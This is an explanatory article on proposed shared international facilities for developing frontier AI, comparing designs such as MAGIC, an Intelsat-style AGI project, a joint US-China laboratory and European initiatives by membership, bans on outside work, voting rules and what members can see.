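# Shared international facilities for developing frontier AI, and what they can guarantee

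## What a shared international AI facility is

A shared international AI facility is an organisation that several governments fund and oversee. It does AI research or trains AI models itself, at one or more sites. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. Under the more ambitious proposals, the facility would build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, including models not yet released. Supporters hope to share the costs and make the technology safer. Rival powers have a further motive to share a facility, because neither can see how far the other's AI has advanced and both may rush as a result.

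Developers train frontier models inside guarded data centres and may not sell their best ones. A foreign government can buy access to a released model and test it. If a model is still in training or has been held back, the government has to guess its capabilities from chip purchases, recruitment and espionage. Guessing too low could leave it unprepared, so a cautious government guesses high, which gives it a reason to push its own developers forward and exempt them from safety rules that would slow them down. Its rival notices this push, or imagines one, and reasons the same way. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that opponents of AI regulation were already invoking national competitiveness, and thought such pressure might strengthen as the technology advanced. Knowing more about the other side would not always reduce the pressure,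 since a government that learns it is a year behind may hurry even more. But some of the hurry comes from mistaken guesses about the rival, and a facility where both sides' scientists work on the same machines could reduce that part.

### The ingredients of frontier AI

How much it could reduce depends on what goes into a frontier model. A model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start at more or less arbitrary values. During training, specialised chips run text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months, using a great deal of electricity. The chips' combined processing power is called compute. Algorithms are the methods that determine how the model's parts connect, how the weights are adjusted, and in what order the data is used. Data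 supplies the examples. Skilled people make the choices, and much of what they know is practical and unwritten.

Weights and algorithms are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Producing that file may have taken many thousands of chips, but copying it takes hours and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Some algorithms fit on a page, and an engineer who changes employers takes them along. According to Ho and colleagues, anyone with working access to a model could also train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its architecture and training to reproduce it.

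Nobody can copy a chip this way. Ho and colleagues noted that the factories and equipment makers needed to produce advanced chips are in a small number of countries. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were using that position to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking machines from China. Chips are therefore the ingredient that outsiders can most easily count, and schemes for monitoring AI usually start with them. But counting chips becomes less useful over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later and be far easier to hide.

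A shared facility pools the scarce, countable ingredients. In the same building it brings every member's scientists close to the ones that copy.

### Four questions that sort the designs

Proposals that use the CERN label can have little else in common. They can be sorted by whether the facility builds frontier models or only studies them, whether its members ban comparable development elsewhere, who its members are, and who receives the results.

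A shared facility that builds AI models can show them to its members, but one that only studies AI must get models from others. Around the time of the 2024 Seoul summit on AI, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, examined a "CERN for AI" that would only do research on existing models. It warned that such a body would depend on commercial laboratories for information they would prefer to keep, and would learn of important findings late. Laboratories have reason to be reluctant, because a researcher with deep access to a model may be able to steal it. Some research avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues observe that researchers can develop tests of a model's behaviour by sending it queries, and that those who study its internal workings need the weights but may manage with an older, less sensitive model. But an older model adds little to mutual knowledge between states. A study-only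 facility does have the advantage of not adding another competitor at the frontier.

A shared facility is exclusive if its members ban comparable development anywhere else. Without that ban, scientists at the joint site learn only what the joint site is doing, and any member can run a second, better-funded project at home. The ban makes any comparable project elsewhere a violation, so someone has to check for violations. This is the work of an inspectorate, a body that checks what others do and develops nothing itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. An exclusive facility therefore needs a separate inspectorate or has to carry out inspections itself.

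A shared facility is easier to set up among allies, who can agree quickly and will trust one another with secrets. But limiting membership to allies makes the facility less useful, because governments seldom fear an ally's hidden progress. Ho and colleagues note that clubs of like-minded states make decisions more easily but may then find it harder to recruit others. They also suggest that a body distributing frontier AI might have to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful ends. Applied strictly, that rule could keep out the governments whose participation would do most to slow a race.

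Finally, receiving the results can mean holding the weights, using the model through an interface that the facility controls, taking a share of the revenue, or reading published papers. The facility cannot take back weights that a member holds, even if the member leaves the organisation, but it can cut off an interface the same day. Different results can also go to different people. Ho and colleagues would publish safety-relevant findings for everyone, and would let member states jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, to give states a reason to join.

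### Panels, standards bodies and access schemes

Many proposals for international AI governance do not involve a shared facility. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions the world might need, from building scientific consensus to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four institutional models with precedents.

| Institution proposed by Ho and colleagues | Its work | Precedents | Is it a shared facility? |
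|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assesses the science and seeks expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | No, an expert panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Sets standards, helps states apply them, possibly monitors compliance | The civil aviation organisation ICAO; the IAEA | No, a standards body, and an inspectorate if it monitors |
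| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquires or develops frontier AI and distributes it | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Only if it develops AI itself |
| AI Safety Project | Does safety research with large computers and companies' models | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Yes, of the study-only kind, if governments fund and oversee it |

The Collaborative could be an access scheme that contracts with companies for their models and passes these on to poorer countries, much as Gavi negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines. It could also train its own models. Ho and colleagues mention another precedent for it, the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War, which belongs to a much more ambitious group of proposals in which an international body holds and controls a dangerous technology.

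Ho and colleagues also judged which functions would serve which goals. For managing the geopolitical pressures around AI, they answered "yes" to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, but only "maybe" to developing frontier AI jointly. These are informed but untested judgements. Their reasons for the "maybe" are that access to jointly made technology could reward states for accepting restrictions, and that a capable neutral coalition would make it less disastrous for any one state to fall behind. Both could work without any member seeing what another is doing, so the claim that a shared facility produces mutual knowledge needs separate arguments.

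### Three borderline cases

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and participating states, buys supercomputers with joint funding and gives research teams time on them. One of these, JUPITER, is an exascale machine, able to perform a billion billion operations a second. It ranks among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and a second exascale machine is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC is not a shared facility in the sense used here, because each team does its own research. The operator can record how many hours each team used, but what a team learns stays with the team unless it publishes. Two rivals could therefore use the same supercomputer for years and learn little about each other's models.

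A network of government testing institutes is the reverse case, since its members share knowledge but have no joint laboratory. Chatham House recounted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada each set up a national AI safety institute around the time of the first AI safety summits, and that the institutes began to sign bilateral cooperation agreements. Each institute answers to its own government. They examined models that companies gave them access to under what were then voluntary commitments. If several governments put these staffs under one board with one budget, the result would be close to the Safety Project and would count as a shared facility that studies models without building them. While the institutes remain separate, each government learns from its partners only what they choose to share.

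The hardest case is a private company with owners all over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, and that foreigners, including the governments of rival powers, buy shares in them. In his fullest example, a single listed American company issues three classes of share, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to key parties as founder shares. No country might hold more than, say, 20%. The US government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.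 The company would spread its data centres over several countries, partly so that other governments could seize some of them if the United States broke its promises.

Bostrom's case for this is largely practical. Property law and stock markets already exist, and today's industry partly resembles the model, whereas a new international organisation could take years or decades to negotiate. It would also have to keep secrets with staff from, in the most inclusive version, nearly 200 countries. He also argues that the scheme is fairer than it looks, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for a project that only Americans own, all in equal shares. He offers the model as an option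 for comparison and says he does not have very high conviction in it.

Share ownership of this kind does not make a laboratory a shared facility by the definition above, because foreign governments hold stock but do not run or oversee the laboratory. The difference matters most for their access to information. A stock-market listing forces a company to make disclosures, which Bostrom gives as one reason leading AI firms have stayed private. But he also notes that US officials can restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information in the defence industry. Foreign investors in an AI company that became central to national security would probably face the same restrictions, leaving them with a claim on the profits but little information about the models. Bostrom concedes that such ownership is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects.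 He adds that a jointly run international project would still face competing national and commercial ones, which is true of any facility that does not ban them.

### What exists in December 2026

When Bostrom surveyed the field in 2025, no international organisation ran a frontier project, and no national government was publicly known to run one. The nearest thing to a change came on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). EFAI is to be a non-profit, open-science research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private founders, including the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The states plan to add 100 million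 chip-hours a year on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

EFAI fits the definition better than anything else Europe has funded, provided the governments keep real oversight of it. It will do its own research, its members are allies, and its results are meant to be open. It does not ban any work elsewhere, and its founders say that Europe must also keep supporting its existing companies. It is less clear whether EFAI will build frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier models that should open in the second quarter of 2027, while the Élysée text describes research "beyond large language models", the type of system behind today's chatbots, and projects too long-term for venture capital. The funding suggests that EFAI will do research rather than compete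 with the leading companies. Private founders will supply an average of €160 million a year, whereas Bostrom wrote in 2025 that frontier companies' capital needs were climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Paperjam's *IA* reported from Luxembourg that the size of each state's contribution was still undecided.

The EU plans to put more money into "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The call for bids that opened in July 2026 envisages up to seven sites and €30 billion in total, but only about €1 billion had been committed and the chips were still American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The plan counts on more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). The centres should be working by mid-2028 (Euronews,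 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*). On 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December.

Even if all seven gigafactories were built, they would resemble the rented supercomputer more than a joint laboratory. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's requirement for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and treats the public contribution as guaranteed demand for the operators. Under Portugal's planned bid, for example, the state would spend up to €200 million on computing time and EuroHPC would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Governments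 become large customers of a data centre, but this does not tell them what its other customers are training.

Two other European schemes are further from the definition. RAISE, which the Commission opened to pledges in October, is an access scheme in which companies such as Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind promise scientists models, computing capacity and other help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries want to steer more than €10 billion into industrial AI, which is joint industrial policy.

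The Commission has nevertheless described several of its plans as a CERN for AI, or something like it. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has long campaigned for an actual CERN for AI, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They argue that CERN succeeded because it rests on a treaty, takes only public money and gathers people and equipment in one place. They find none of these features in the gigafactories or in the Commission's research grants for AI in science. EFAI, which their article does not discuss, meets part of their objection because it is a laboratory. However, private founders are providing most of its initial funding, and its first commitments run for five years, while CERN's treaty has lasted seven decades.

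None of these projects includes the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, and much of their purpose is to reduce dependence on those two countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that, at the Paris conference where EFAI began, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and President Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race". If EFAI keeps its promise of open science, officials in Washington and Beijing will be able to read European researchers' findings, but they will learn nothing from them about each other.

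## The main proposals and their rules

Nobody has built a shared facility that includes the leading AI powers, so the rules for one exist only in proposals. Six proposals cover most of the options. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory as the only place in the world where anyone may legally develop advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes a joint venture, "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States would hold 52% and eight allies a combined 15%. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one.

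Two of the six proposals leave out both countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computers but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. *CERN for AI*, which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote on behalf of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is written for the EU. The newest design is the Consortium, a joint US-Chinese regime in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. The scenario's recommended course is called Plan A.

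| Design | Members | Ban on comparable work elsewhere | Who decides | Where the chips are | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Yes, above a compute limit | No rule given | One secure site in a neutral country | All signatories, after safety checks |
| Intelsat for AGI | US and eight allies; others can buy in | Yes, unless the organisation approves | Votes by equity | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Profits by equity; restricted access for outsiders that comply |
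| Joint US-China laboratory | US and China | No | No rule given | Training site open; chips for running models split about equally | Each country gets its own version |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers | No | Managers with wide freedom, under state oversight | A few core sites | Founders would decide |
| European CERN for AI | EU states, later perhaps partners | No | Strong leadership under democratic oversight | One to five computing hubs | Participating governments and businesses |
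| The Consortium | US and China; others nearly voteless | Yes, outside licensed data centres | Bargaining between governments | Data centres that the other side audits | Everyone gets access to the models |

### One laboratory and a ban on all others

Hausenloy and colleagues doubt that governments can control an AI system by testing it after developers have finished it. Because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, they want someone to watch every large training run and have the power to stop it. They conclude that all such runs should take place in one laboratory.

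To enforce this, member states would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI developers rely on, to block them. These companies already track the size of their customers' runs, so Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for new domestic monitoring. Members would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

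The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations. Juijn and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 10²⁵ to train, so the ban would have stopped other companies from repeating what OpenAI had already done. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, but they concede that such a limit might eventually stop working.

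Researchers at the laboratory would start with models of roughly GPT-4's ability and look for designs whose behaviour they can understand and bound. They would build a more capable system only after proving the last one safe. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. They recognise that putting everyone in one place could make research narrower and slower. A network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might do better research, but would be harder to secure.

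Hausenloy and colleagues would let any state join and want wide participation in the ban, but for security they would limit the laboratory's most advanced research to a few members. Most members would therefore give up the right to develop frontier AI in exchange for scientific results, such as new medical treatments, and later a share of the economic gains from more general systems. The division is meant to be "equitable", but there is no formula for it.

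There is no voting rule either. Someone would have to judge whether a system is safe enough to extend or release, and members that had banned all other development would depend entirely on that judgement. *Taking control (2023)*, a later restatement of the idea, promises democratic oversight and would let development go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had found it safe and beneficial. That condition would be difficult to apply if the leaders disagreed.

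Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the ban is politically feasible. They imagine it could begin with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development, and they offer MAGIC as one possibility among several. Their most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries replaced chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That treaty could rely on substitutes, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical support so far for the safer kinds of AI their laboratory would pursue.

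### How Intelsat shared out the votes

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had to settle how a dominant country and its partners would run a new technology together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats its early years as a precedent for AI. The United States had the technology and the money to build the network alone, but the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system for rich countries only. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed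 interim agreements that founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii helped raise the US share to 60.1%. New members could together receive up to 17% of the votes, but the US share could never fall below 50.5%. The US could therefore always pass routine decisions and block any proposal it opposed.

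For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes as well. European governments could delay but not permanently block decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellite system itself. If members had not agreed on these after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which the three non-European partners could supply. According to Forethought, most decisions were unanimous in practice.

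The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival system, which they had considered threatening to do. The terms were also temporary. The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent ones, which began in 1969 and produced agreements that took effect in 1973. From then on, the US could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and COMSAT gave up management over a transition that ended in 1979.

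American negotiators had expected to lose influence later, so they wanted control in the early years, when members would choose the type of satellite. They used that control to get geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Competition later weakened its near-monopoly, and its members privatised it in 2001.

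Forethought identifies several ways in which AI differs from satellite communications. AI's military uses matter more, which would make Washington less willing to share. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information from American military systems because of export rules. Private companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips, whereas the US government controlled every American launch rocket. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, especially for chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips made in Taiwan by TSMC. This strengthens the partners' bargaining position but could also slow negotiations.

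The promise to renegotiate may also be worth less for an AI project. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the partners could expect a stronger position later. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grew instead, Washington might be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. Its history does not recommend an international AGI project, nor does it rank Intelsat clearly above CERN or the Manhattan Project as a model.

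### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's 2026 proposal turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The founders would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Taiwan could not be a founder either, a rule intended to make membership easier for China to accept.

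The organisation would own its models but hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop them, much as Intelsat bought its satellites from contractors. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers it worthwhile if the project gains a lead large enough to let it slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

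A lead of that kind requires others to hold back. In the summary of the proposal, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is looser and would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the organisation approved and could check that the model would be unable to automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, although the organisation could change it.

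Non-member countries that respect the limit and do not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted access to models, a share of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

Each member's share of the votes would match its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and countries in good standing would hold 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

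The United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone with 52% of the equity, because only governments may vote. Equity bought by companies carries no votes, so each government's share of the vote grows as companies buy in. If companies bought the whole 23%, 77 votes would remain, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold equity carries no votes.

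The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. It ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions among the benefits of full membership. The table gives the American share of the vote under both readings.

| Buyers of the 23% | US share if countries in good standing vote | US share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
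| Governments and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy 22 points, governments one | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

To keep the United States below two-thirds, other governments have to buy only a little more than one percentage point if countries in good standing vote, but more than eleven if they do not. Companies could well buy a large part of what is on sale, since Forethought admits them partly to raise more capital.

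The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would have to persuade five others. The Five Eyes together would fall one short, and the four chip countries could block a decision if they stayed united. The allies would therefore have real power over major decisions, whatever companies bought.

The draft treaty in the appendix omits it. Major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes, and amending the treaty counts as a major decision. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could therefore rewrite the organisation's rules alone. The omission looks like an oversight, because Forethought wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Intelsat's formula required 12.5% from other members on top of the American votes, so the United States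 needed partners however large its share was. Forethought also proposes technical safeguards against an American takeover, including kill switches and model weights divided among the founders, but these would have a poor foundation if one member could change the voting rule alone.

Even with the founders' rule, the timing favours the United States. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreements, and permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The partners could therefore still be waiting for better terms when the organisation made its most important decisions about AGI.

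Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to continue the research. It calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It tentatively supports an international project, but worries that one would be more unusual than well-regulated private development and more prone to bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power.

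### Sharing control with China

Goldstein and Salib begin with the rival country that Forethought would admit only as a junior member. They fear that whichever country falls behind in AI might attack the leader before its advantage becomes permanent. They consider arms control a poor remedy because a government that gives up frontier AI loses its medical, scientific and economic benefits, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could keep the other country from falling behind by sharing its models. But the two governments would have trouble trusting each other, because either could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

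Their solution is a joint laboratory better than any other in the world, which they hope would leave both sides little reason to cheat. It might, for example, combine the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and then adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values.

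The two governments would also divide the chips that run the finished models roughly equally. A country with one ten-thousandth as many chips as the other could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies, so owning the same model would not make the two countries equals. Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan, and the gap in computing capacity supports their view. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. An equal division of all this capacity would have required the United States to give up the equivalent of about 424,000 chips, or two-fifths of its total.

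Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the laboratory's two equal owners would settle a disagreement, for instance over whether a model was too dangerous to train further. Nobody could break a tie. The plan gives no role to other countries, including some that make the chips.

The Consortium in *AI 2040* would also include the United States and China, but it would inspect AI development and set limits on it, leaving the development itself to existing companies. Its purpose is to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and then move almost all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic,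 OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there, under a limit on capabilities that both countries would raise at the same pace.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes a plan to put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other power could destroy them if the deal collapsed. He objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they have governments of their own. He makes a similar point about Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could all demand something in return for their cooperation. Forethought wants South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as founders because they have this bargaining power.

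Other states would eventually join Plan A as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", following the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The results would spread widely because companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*.

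An episode in the scenario shows how the Consortium would make decisions. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress towards a model that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, because nobody could be sure that a model tested before release would stay safe. Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. More generally, the Consortium bans whatever a majority of nations considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

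A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Countries sign agreements to make the outcome of disputes more predictable than a contest of strength. Here, each would give its main rival the ability to cripple its economy without knowing how they would settle a dispute before either side used that power. The reviewer suspects that the gap is not an accident, since a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. He thinks case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation if each side could see the other's research. That may be true once the deal is in force, but the reviewer's objection also applies when the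 two governments are deciding whether to sign.

China's reasons for signing are also uncertain. In the scenario, it is losing the race and welcomes an enforced tie. The same author conceded that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, although the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and subtitles its announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names Ryan Greenblatt among the people behind the scenario. Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for.

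### Partnerships without the two leaders

If the United States and China stay out of a shared programme, no member is far enough ahead to dictate terms. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want mid-sized powers to develop frontier AI together in this way. Countries that buy American or Chinese AI depend on suppliers that can raise the price, reduce the quality or cut off access, but those that refuse to buy it may fall behind economically and militarily. Few of these countries could pay for a frontier programme alone. But training a model costs the same however many people use it, so several countries can share one training programme and then each pay to run the model at home.

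Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and some forecasts they cite are far higher. The partnership they propose would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, because a research team needs many good people in one place. Managers would have enough freedom to act quickly. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them to everyone. Abecassis and colleagues leave these choices open out of respect for the founders' sovereignty, so the blueprint has no voting rule to test.

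The blueprint's weakest point is hardware. The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of only 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027, but the target date is now mid-2028. The chips would also come largely from American companies, according to the blueprint's notes, so the US government could still obstruct a partnership intended to be independent of the United States.

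The blueprint expresses more confidence about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. But that figure includes researchers who left those countries to work in American laboratories, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to return.

Juijn and colleagues make a similar case for the EU and are more specific about money. They want €30–35 billion over three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. Researchers would work at a single hub, with their computers at one to five other sites. Private companies could contribute after careful screening and build on the public research, and like-minded countries outside the EU could become partners. Juijn and colleagues compare the EU's shared supercomputers, which then had about 32,000 AI chips, with Microsoft, which was reportedly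 aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

Neither group would forbid others to develop AI. Both want to reach or come close to the frontier, and their members could not impose a ban on the United States or China anyway. Abecassis and colleagues think their partnership would be useful even if it never led, because it would bring researchers home and give its members more weight in negotiations. They admit that keeping up would probably take much more investment than governments have planned. Juijn and colleagues also acknowledge that AI progress could slow down, which would weaken the case for spending so much so quickly.

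### Feasibility, inclusion and shared control

Voting rules matter most where the facility is exclusive. In other organisations, a member that loses a vote can pursue the same project at home. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would ban this, so any member with a veto could stop frontier development for everyone, while members without one would have to accept the others' decisions. The ban would end the race, but it also makes it harder for governments to agree on who decides.

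Forethought deals with this by making the terms attractive to the United States, which has the most to give up. Much of the disadvantage would fall on China. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, the United States and the other eight founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough for a major decision, and China would not count under the founders' rule. It would give up its own frontier programme for a share of the profits and a vote that could never block a decision by itself. Forethought considers China less likely to join such a project than one led by the United Nations, and lists racing or conflict as a possible result.

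Goldstein and Salib's proposal would give China a better reason to join by offering it equality, but it would require the United States to give up its advantage in chips as well as in models. The Consortium would require smaller concessions, since each country would keep its companies and the leaders would bargain over the rest, but its members would share control only as far as their relative power allowed. The partnerships of mid-sized countries could divide control most evenly, but they would leave the American and Chinese programmes untouched.

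Intelsat's history shows that allies will accept a minority of the votes when the leader is far ahead and promises better terms later. It doesn't show that a rival will, because the Soviet Union was never part of that bargain. American officials avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because they feared Soviet delay, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A Chinese frontier programme outside a shared AI facility would be much harder to ignore, because it would give the members the same reason to hurry that they had before the facility existed.

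## What members of a shared facility can see

Before joining a shared facility, a government would want to know what its scientists could learn there that they could not learn from outside. Transparency is how much one party can observe of another's activity, whether or not anyone is checking a rule. It depends on who sees, what they see and how soon, all of which can vary a great deal within one facility. An engineer on a training run may watch a model improve from day to day, while a minister in the engineer's home country may learn of the progress only from the annual report.

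Members that can see clearly into the facility may still not know what other members are doing in laboratories at home. CERN publishes its results for everyone, so its member states get votes and a share of the work, but little privileged knowledge. A frontier AI facility would probably show its members things that it kept from the public, and might show some members more than others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* suggests tiers of membership, which would let more countries join while protecting sensitive technology. Countries in the lowest tier might learn little more than the public.

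### How members learn what happens inside

Staff see the most, and see it first. If every team has staff from several countries, a director who wants to divert chips or researchers to one country's private project needs all of those staff to keep quiet. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage relies on this in his plan for a civilian project that companies and countries would join in stages. He wants the world to be confident that staff who knew the truth would quickly disprove any false claim by the project's leaders, for instance about who can use a model or change its goals. He would also invest in whistleblower procedures and replace leaders where necessary.

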